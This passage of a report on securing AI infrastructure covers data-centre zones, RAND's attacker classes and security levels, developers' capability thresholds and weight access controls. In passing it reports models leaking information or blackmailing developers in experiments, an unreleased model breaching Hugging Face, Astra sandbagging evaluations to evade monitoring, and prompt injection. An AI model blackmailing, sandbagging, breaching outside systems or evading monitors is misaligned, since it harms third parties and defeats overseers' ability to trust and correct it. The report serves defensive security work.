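# Hardening AI infrastructure and using model evaluations to decide how

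## What has to be protected, and from whom

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models on clusters of accelerators (graphics processors and similar chips). They save each model as a set of very large files and load those files onto servers that answer users' requests. Hardening this infrastructure means removing weaknesses and unneeded access, and adding independent barriers so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next.

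Testing the model is part of deciding what to protect and from whom. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It shows what a thief would gain by copying the model and what the model could do to the machines it runs on. A *behaviour evaluation* tests what a model tends to do when it has the chance, such as leaving its assigned scope. Several developers have published a *safety framework*, a policy that sets *capability thresholds*, the levels of measured ability at which the developer has committed to stronger protection. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research institute RAND, found no concrete plans for security measures in these policies. RAND tried to supply some with its own scale of attackers and security levels.

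### One model, four zones

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones. NIST had earlier used the same zones for supercomputers. The zones are easiest to learn by following one model through them.

Training happens in the *computing zone*. Fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and a second high-speed network joins the racks, so tens of thousands of accelerators can work as one machine. Training adjusts the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

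The training job periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*, to the *data storage zone*, which also holds the training data. It needs checkpoints because hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed node can halt a run that has lasted for weeks. Once training ends, software called an *inference server* loads the finished weights from storage into accelerators in the computing zone and uses the model to answer requests.

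Users' requests enter through the *access zone*, where a gateway routes each request to a server, limits how many requests a customer can send, and filters content. Data-transfer machines in the same zone move bulk data in and out of the site. Traffic that leaves the site is called *outbound traffic*, or egress.

Administrators work from the *management zone*, which holds the job schedulers, user identities, monitoring and logs. It also connects to each server's baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard that can restart the machine, change how it boots and install firmware regardless of what the operating system is doing. An intruder who controls the management network can therefore operate at a lower level than most of the other defences.

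Guo and Tomlinson list fourteen threats and challenges. They do not sort them by zone, but most have an obvious home:

- **Computing:** escapes from virtual environments, leaks between customers on shared hardware, flaws in the accelerators, and defective chips that silently produce wrong arithmetic.
- **Data storage:** theft or poisoning of data, and poor records of where data came from.
- **Access:** floods of expensive requests, hostile prompts, and interception on the long-distance links between sites that train one model together.
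- **Management:** tampered firmware, and the logging and audit duties that come with regulated data.
- **All four:** sheer scale, the supply chain, insiders, and an attack surface that keeps growing while attackers use AI too.

The list doesn't include likelihoods, so it is useful for checking that nothing has been forgotten but is little help in deciding where to spend first. It also leaves out the building, its power and cooling, and the staff, because NIST is covering those separately.

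### What can be lost

Weights usually come first because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief who copies the weights pays only to run the model. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the safety training. Nobody can recall a leaked copy, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

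Training data is expensive to collect and may include medical or other personal records. User data passes through more places than people tend to expect, including the gateway's logs, the accelerators' memory and any company documents the model retrieves to answer a question. Outputs also need some protection, because an attacker can send a model huge numbers of queries and train a cheaper imitation on the answers (distillation).

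Models have to be protected from sabotage as well as theft. Someone who can alter training data or weights can plant a hidden behaviour or subtly degrade the model. Thiergart argues that such sabotage stays attractive even to a rival who has caught up and has nothing left to steal, and that it would be very hard to notice if done slowly and covertly.

Test results need the same protection as other assets, though they are rarely listed among them. If a capability score determines how much security a model gets, anyone who can edit the evaluation logs or swap the checkpoint under test for a weaker one can get a dangerous model classified as harmless. Undetected arithmetic errors could also distort a score without an attacker.

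The last thing to protect is availability, the ability to keep training and serving models. Protecting it makes secrecy harder. Frequent checkpoints let a training run recover from hardware failure, but each one is another copy of the model to guard.

### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them. Each *security level*, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number.

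| Class | People, time and budget | Example | Level, with one typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: login with a second factor |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A lone professional trying many targets | SL2: weights stay on servers, off laptops |
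| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | A disgruntled researcher | SL3: staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| OC4, standard state operation | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | A foreign intelligence agency | SL4: hardware caps the rate at which data can leave |
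| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few operations a leading power cares about most | SL5: outside production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, and the number of independent security layers doubles from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The assurance is weaker at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

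The levels are based on a catalogue of 38 ways to attack weights, in nine categories, ranging from running unauthorised code and stealing credentials to bribery, wiretaps, supply-chain attacks and armed break-in. Some exploit a *zero-day*, a software flaw unknown to its maker when an attacker first uses it. Others rely on old flaws that already have a *CVE*, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, but were never patched. RAND asked experts to score how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, and put the countermeasure into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 are probably within reach of states but not of OC1 to OC3, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them. Strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another; excellent patching, for example, does not protect against a bribed administrator.

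These scores pool the judgement of 32 experts RAND interviewed, who converged on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. What each attacker class can do may also be changing. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more capable. If so, $10,000 buys a more capable attack than it did in 2024, and a defence built for OC2 stops fewer real attackers than its label suggests.

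Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3, but neither estimate comes from an audit.

RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that an SL5 site for running finished models can be built with proven technology if the operator accepts fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Training and research need far more freedom than these restrictions allow. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit industry group, aims to reach SL5 across a frontier developer's whole infrastructure in 2028 or 2029.

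### Know-how is harder to confine than weights

A rival can also steal research know-how, the techniques and design choices that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's scale to cover this know-how.

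Their catalogue has 44 attack routes, most of them inherited from the work on weights. Six are new:

- drawing secrets out of someone in conversation
- former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside the premises
- poisoning training data so that a model later gathers secrets for removal

Weights are easier to protect than know-how. They run to terabytes, they can be kept in a few known places, and most people who use them never need to read the raw numbers. The SL2 rule that keeps weights off laptops prevents a whole family of attacks, but there is no equivalent rule for what a researcher remembers. Know-how is also spread across code, documents and chat messages, and some of the most valuable ideas are very short. Participants in the authors' workshop thought the attention mechanism, the core idea of the transformer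 design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

The authors therefore build their levels around compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that no single employee, device or planted spy holds all of it. At the second level, employees informally share information only with those who need to know it. The third level has formal compartments, the fourth separates them cryptographically, and at the fifth nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments. That last rule would hinder research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

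An asset with more attack routes does not necessarily deserve more security spending. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to apply stolen know-how. A thief who has those resources can also use the know-how to improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2.

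### The model as a possible intruder

The attackers RAND considers are all people, but more recent work also treats the model as a possible attacker. An *agent*, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, needs credentials and access to be useful, which puts it in the position of an employee. Guo and Tomlinson therefore count agents among the insiders. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urge government agencies and contractors to do the same, because the models they use may hold authorised access to classified networks.

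Much of the evidence about models' motives comes from experiments. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* describes models that leaked information or blackmailed their developers in research settings, and calls these preliminary forms of the behaviour. Access and ability are less speculative, because in 2026 models under test reached real systems outside their test environments. A model can also do harm without bad motives. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and the model carries them out with its legitimate permissions.

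A capable agent doesn't fit RAND's scale well. The scale puts insiders in OC3 on the assumption that they have a lot of access but much less skill and money than a professional team. An agent that scores well on a hacking evaluation has both the access and the skill. Capability tests therefore bear directly on the design of the machines, because a high score means that controls designed to stop a disgruntled employee are too weak.

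In the first draft of the Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat. They say defences against states largely cover this threat, and they include no measures specific to it yet. Their claim is convincing for limits on outbound traffic, which work the same way whether a person or a model sends the data. It is less convincing for personnel security, because reference interviews and confidentiality agreements don't work on a model, and the nearest substitute for a background check is a behaviour evaluation.

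The usual precaution is a *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which code or an agent runs apart from other systems. Engineers often build one from a *container*, an isolated set of processes that shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. Sharing the kernel makes containers lightweight and quick to start, but a kernel flaw can let code escape onto the host. A *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, is harder to break out of.

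### Where ordinary data-centre practice falls short

Banks and hospitals have run secure data centres for decades, and much of what they know applies to AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It finds that many of the standards' controls are still essential, but several of their assumptions are wrong for such a site.

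One such assumption behind conventional defences is that traffic can be inspected at the network boundary and between internal segments. In a training cluster, most traffic never crosses the boundary, because accelerators constantly exchange updates with one another, often by writing directly into each other's memory. The fabric that carries this traffic has no natural inspection points, and monitoring tools from office networks may not cope with the volume. An intruder who gets inside can therefore move around with little scrutiny.

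Sharing hardware also creates risk. Cloud operators split accelerators among customers to keep the hardware busy. If the system does not clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read what the last one left. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attackers corrupted a model by disturbing GPU memory. They describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want their data private, model owners want their weights safe, and the operator has to guard against code from both. Two hardware techniques address part of this problem. *Confidential computing* runs code in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read, and *attestation* gives an outside party a signed hardware report of the software and firmware a machine is running.

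The size of model weights helps the defender where a site's outbound connection is narrow. RAND counts terabytes of weights as an advantage because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block. But a site that routinely sends datasets and checkpoints to other facilities has the capacity to send out a model too, and the theft would look much like normal work. Checkpoints also need more protection than ordinary standards tend to give backups, because each one is a complete, portable copy of the site's most valuable asset. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends guarding checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

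The software also needs protection, and much of it is open source and changes fast. In December 2022 attackers got a malicious package called torchtriton into the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In 2024 a criminal group poisoned code repositories on the sharing sites Hugging Face and GitHub. A *package mirror* is an internal server that fetches and stores packages so that other machines need no internet access. It lets an operator check incoming packages in one place. Responding to a bad package is harder on a cluster than in an office, because taking a cluster offline wastes very expensive computing time.

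Standards bodies have mostly responded by keeping NIST's existing catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and listing the differences in an "overlay". In May, NIST (2026) finished an overlay for supercomputers, which starts from the catalogue's moderate baseline and adapts 60 controls to machines for which speed is a basic requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation would start from the high baseline for AI training sites, which seems the better fit for an asset that states want to steal. RAND's levels are also moving towards standards and overlays. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and an overlay for SL5.

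The top level, SL5, would differ greatly from normal operations. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues confine the machines that handle the weights to enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Transfers too large for that limit have to travel on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

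## Using capability tests to decide how well weights must be protected

Most developers match a model's protection to its abilities rather than guarding every model as if a foreign intelligence agency wanted it. They test the model, compare the results with a threshold they wrote down beforehand, and strengthen security once the model crosses it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found this comparison in most of them.

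### From test result to security requirement

The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with choosing which capabilities to track. A capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tests must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be one that people could not cause with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible. Three capabilities qualify: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning the automation of AI research. OpenAI puts nuclear weapons on a lesser watch list, partly because it cannot fully study the subject without classified information.

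Testers then try to get as much out of the model as an attacker could. They use its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). Using this version suits decisions about weight security because a thief can train the refusals away. Automated tests come first, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would mean that a model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as expert assessments or laboratory studies, then check the automated results.

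An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and judges which level the model has reached, so the score alone doesn't determine the rating. A *High* rating means the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. A *Critical* rating means it could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

For a High model, OpenAI requires a list of security practices while the model is still in development, including layered barriers, access only for those who need it, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. OpenAI may not release the model until it also has adequate safeguards against severe harm. For a Critical model, the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified adequate controls, but it does not list any security practices.

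OpenAI reasons that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A High cyber rating therefore triggers not only security against theft but also safeguards against the model itself when OpenAI uses it widely in-house.

### Three policies compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold regardless of its rivals and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans refer to *ASL-3* (AI Safety Level 3), a package of safeguards from its earlier policies.

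| Capability | OpenAI: threshold and required security | Anthropic: threshold, own plan and industry recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help. Requires the High security list | Significantly helps people with basic technical training. Plan: keep ASL-3 protections. Recommendation: prevent opportunistic theft |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat unaided. Halt until a standard exists | Replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need. Plan: at least ASL-3. Recommendation: roughly SL4 |
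| Cyberattack | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice. Requires the High list. Critical: does so with zero-days across many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks from a broad goal. Halt until a standard exists | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Requires the High list. Critical: fully automates research. Halt until a standard exists | Could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress. Plan: ambitious security research and logs of all critical development work. Recommendation: roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders |

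Anthropic has a fourth threshold, for models with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. It plans to respond mostly with monitoring and public reporting. The most important difference between the two companies is in the cyberattack row. At OpenAI, a model's hacking ability alone can be enough to require stronger protection of its weights. Anthropic's table has no such trigger, even though a model that can break into hardened systems is clearly worth stealing.

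The policies also differ in how clearly they identify the attackers. OpenAI refers to "external and internal adversaries" and to general standards such as ISO 27001 and SP 800-53, but never states how much skill or money its defences should withstand. For known weapons, Anthropic focuses on individuals and fairly small teams. For automated research, it recommends that theft should not help even groups backed by the strongest states, and that controls should bind every employee, including the chief executive. "Roughly SL4" seems too low for that aim, because stopping such states' top-priority operations takes SL5 on RAND's scale. Under Anthropic's policy, developers and states bound by a credible common safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

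Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses "critical capability levels" as its thresholds. The April update added "tracked capability levels" in some domains and a stricter standard called Security Level 2+. Google's earlier versions took their security levels from RAND. If Level 2 still means what it does in RAND's scale, the new standard requires more than protection against a lone professional, but less than full protection against a crime syndicate or an insider. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers both additions improvements, but criticises the new governance section as thin and the framework as too dependent on the company's own judgement.

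Company insiders make the decision in all three cases. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides. The leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which can make recommendations but cannot block a decision. A board committee oversees the decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If they justify a decision largely by arguing that other developers' models are just as risky, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary of Google's policy, describes an internal body that must approve a written safety case before broad deployment.

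### What has loosened and what has tightened

Anthropic has weakened its commitments the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry, so security at roughly SL4 is a recommendation, with no date by which Anthropic must reach it. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

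The new version requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its models' abilities, the protections in place and the remaining risk. It must also publish a roadmap of security goals and grade itself on them. An outside review is compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits information needed to judge the risk.

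OpenAI's 2025 version has a different exception, under which the company may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The exception makes some sense for misuse, since stealing a model gains a criminal little if an equivalent is free to download. But it could start a chain of reductions, each justified by the last. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, argues more broadly that the document commits the company to little, because the sections on safeguards mostly omit how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

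OpenAI tightened its security sharply in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a new framework was coming. In September, OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds to rate a model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's protections by stage, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release.

Google has mostly added requirements. Google DeepMind (2025) attached recommended security levels to its critical capability levels in February of that year and raised the standard further in version 3.1.

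### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3

The first prominent security upgrade under one of these policies came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could store or deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up test had confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger.

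Tests had placed every earlier Claude model clearly below the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it, so the company activated ASL-3 as a precaution, though it had not concluded that the model was over the threshold. The new controls on the weights included a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

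Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect against criminals and other non-state groups, but not against states' most sophisticated targeted operations. Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope in version 2.2 of its policy. Whether or not the change was technically justified, it exposed a weakness in self-imposed standards, since a company can narrow them shortly before it has to meet them.

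### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision, this time about hacking. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models over cyber concerns.

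On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the result was hard to interpret because the flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text, and during the test it also found and used two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it discovered unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

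OpenAI had already begun to act on the preliminary result. In August it introduced encryption and stronger protection for the weights, isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and more monitoring. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, confirms that the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened access to them. Each Astra model also had to pass behaviour evaluations and go through a period of restricted use before broad internal use.

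Some of these measures followed an actual breach rather than a test. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after that incident. The company held its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The test result later raised the requirements for one model in particular.

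The case also exposed the gap in the 2025 framework. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Instead, it announced the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after it could no longer rule that level out, and worked out the new controls while some Astra work continued under them. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new standard, so it is debatable whether this counts as the promised halt. Its published accounts also do not identify the class of attacker that the encrypted checkpoints should withstand, so an outsider cannot match "Critical" to a RAND level.

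CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI also chose not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". That decision concerned the model's safety, not whether its weights were secure enough.

### How test results can mislead

A low score may only mean that the testers did not find the best way to use the model. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability and reassesses as methods improve. Reassessment helps less once a model is stolen, because the company no longer controls the copy and the thief can keep improving it for years with new tools and further training. A threshold for weight security should therefore account for what the model might be able to do later, as well as what it did in testing.

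Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder to correct for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra had instructions to do this, and OpenAI found it less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. The finding doesn't undermine Astra's cyber rating, which is already at the top level, because sandbagging can't raise a rating. But it does make low scores harder to trust in other areas and for future models. OpenAI's policy is to either find a testing method that overcomes the underperformance or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. The second option is safer for weight security, but the decision then depends again on a judgement about how much ability to assume.

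Even an accurate evaluation can come too late to protect weights saved earlier in training. Training produces checkpoints long before the final evaluation, and a nearly finished checkpoint may be almost as useful to a thief as the released model. OpenAI tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A developer that doesn't test during development may store checkpoints for months before learning that they needed stronger security.

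The wording of the thresholds is also open to interpretation. In the Astra case, experts had to decide whether attacks on a browser and an operating system showed ability across "many" hardened critical systems. Biology thresholds have the same problem, with terms such as "meaningful" and "significantly help". Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is acceptable, and acknowledges that people will disagree about what counts as a strong argument.

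The thresholds for automated research are more exact. Anthropic's second test for crossing its threshold is met if the rate of AI progress doubles and Anthropic finds it plausible that automation caused much of the increase. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that rate, two years' progress would happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. OpenAI's equivalent threshold is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

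OpenAI calls its precise measure a lagging indicator because a developer can only confirm such a speed-up once it is well under way. By then, someone may already have stolen the model that caused it. Anthropic can act on an expected doubling without waiting to observe one, and OpenAI also has a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Both allow earlier action, but they rely on the judgement that the numbers were supposed to replace.

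### Waiting for the test or building in advance

The SL5 Task Force raises the more basic objection that the strongest protection depends on buildings, specialised hardware and organisational skills that take years to acquire, so developers cannot add them at short notice after an alarming test result. The first draft of its standard therefore concentrates on measures with long lead times. The Task Force argues that developers must start now to have even the option of SL5 in 2028 or 2029.

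Astra's timetable supports the objection. Only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning and the model's release. In that time the company could encrypt checkpoints, restrict networks and move some of its work to safer environments, but it could not have designed and built a new data centre. If Astra had needed SL5, OpenAI would have had to choose between delaying the release for years and releasing the model with inadequate protection, and it would have been under intense pressure to reinterpret the threshold.

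The usual objection to protecting every model at the highest level is that it would waste money and slow research. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore aims to address risks in proportion to their severity. OpenAI's experience supports this concern. In August, the company put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference computing it monitors, and reported that its wider security changes had caused great cost and delay to its research. Many workloads were still waiting to move to secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests that a blanket rule would also have delayed research meant to make models safer.

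Those costs are a good reason not to run every experiment under SL5 restrictions, but a weaker reason to delay building a facility that could meet them. Anthropic's worry about losing ground to less careful rivals likewise concerns pauses in development, and a company can reserve land, order hardware and design a secure site while its research continues. It may spend money on capacity it never needs, but it keeps the option of using a secure site, which it would lose by starting late.

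The disagreement is therefore largely about how far ahead developers can foresee a threshold. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before its models approached these levels, and still had no security standard for Critical models when Astra forced it to address the question in August 2026. Developers should use forecasts to decide what security to build, because only forecasts give enough notice. Tests are better suited to deciding which models go into the most secure facility. Anthropic's plans for ambitious security research already tend toward this approach, although the company has not committed to a date for SL4 or SL5.

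### When the developer publishes the weights

All of these security triggers assume that the developer wants to keep the weights private. If it publishes them for anyone to download, theft no longer matters for that model, and the developer has to use the capability test to decide whether publication is acceptable. That test should be more demanding. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a major change that can require a new assessment, and suggests that testers fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), since outsiders will be able to do the same.

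Once a model's weights get out, most of the safeguards that justify releasing it through a company's own service disappear. The developer can no longer monitor requests, suspend accounts or limit the strongest abilities to trusted customers, and users can train away refusals. If a later test finds a dangerous ability, the developer cannot take the weights back.

A model with a low capability score still needs other kinds of security. The developer has to stop attackers from tampering with the weights before publication, and to protect its unreleased models, training data and know-how. Anyone who runs the downloaded model has to secure the server, the users' data and any tools the model can reach. For example, a hospital running a modest open model on patient records may need strong protection even though the weights are public.

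## Restricting access to the weights and limiting what can leave

When a capability test shows that a model needs strong protection, the developer has to decide who can access the weights, which programs can read them, and how much data can leave the machines that hold them. The developer needs to find every copy of the weights first, because encryption doesn't protect a copy nobody knows about, and a cap on outbound traffic doesn't help if a second copy can leave over an uncapped link.

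### Finding the copies and deleting most of them

The inventory should cover every file from which someone could run the model, including the finished weights, training checkpoints, fine-tuned and compressed versions, backups, and copies on serving machines. Copies held by outside cloud companies count too. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists controls that partners hosting its models must have, such as access approval and audit logs. For each copy, the operator records where it is, which people and programs can read it, which networks it can reach, and when to delete it.

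At SL2, RAND tolerates researchers copying the weights to internal servers, as long as the developer either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches the network for them. At SL3, employees can no longer make extra copies. The developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production. It runs nothing less secure on those machines and doesn't share them with other organisations. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, such as one for a new data centre.

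These restrictions mainly stop opportunists who find a forgotten backup and employees who would quietly copy a model to a private server. Researchers lose the convenience of a personal copy. Some also lose their tools, because popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings reads all the weights directly, and RAND's SL3 rules allow that only on an isolated network or a server with capped output. Deleting old checkpoints on a schedule disrupts less work, provided the training team keeps enough recent ones to recover from hardware failures.

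### Encrypting the rest and keeping the keys elsewhere

RAND asks for 128-bit encryption at SL1 and 256-bit encryption at SL2, but where the key is kept matters more than its length. If the key is in a settings file beside the weights, a thief takes both. A *hardware security module* is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally without releasing them. Commonly, each checkpoint has its own key, which is encrypted with a master key that never leaves the module. Destroying a checkpoint's key makes every copy of that checkpoint unreadable, including any the inventory missed.

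Developers should also check the methods that protect keys in transit and sign software, and should retire 1024-bit RSA keys. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reported that Stephen Weis of Anthropic had factored an 896-bit RSA number, and that he considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets.

Encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a drive, reads a misconfigured storage account or taps the line between two sites, but not from an intruder on a server that has already decrypted them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. Researchers barely notice the encryption. The larger drawback is that a developer could accidentally lose its own model by losing a key, especially at SL5, where RAND allows no recovery route.

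RAND also proposed a more ambitious device for SL5 that would hold the weights as well as the keys. It would run and fine-tune the model but have no function for outputting the weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024, and it was unclear how a large number of such devices could train a model together without leaking the weights through the updates they exchange.

### Making credentials narrow and short-lived

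Stealing a login is usually easier than breaking encryption, so each credential should give as little access as possible for as short a time as possible. Under RAND's SL2, staff confirm sensitive actions with a physical security key, either every time or whenever they haven't used the key for about a minute. Under SL3, nobody has permanent access, and outside services have no access at all.

RAND also limits how many people can have each kind of access at SL3. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could never be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

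Anthropic seems to have put some restrictions on access to its model weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is, lists ten controls on the weights. Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and the system rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how fully any given control applies.

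Access limits should apply to programs as well as people. An inference server should be able to read only the model it serves, and a training job should lose its access when it finishes. Agents should have their own identities with limited permissions rather than use an employee's.

An overly broad credential can expose more models than intended, as happened at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes.

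Nobody took any weights, because the key let its holders send requests to the model but not read its weights. But a key restricted to the contractors' assigned work would not have given them access to Mythos Preview at all, and one that expired after a few hours would have forced them to exploit the flaw repeatedly, with more chances of discovery.

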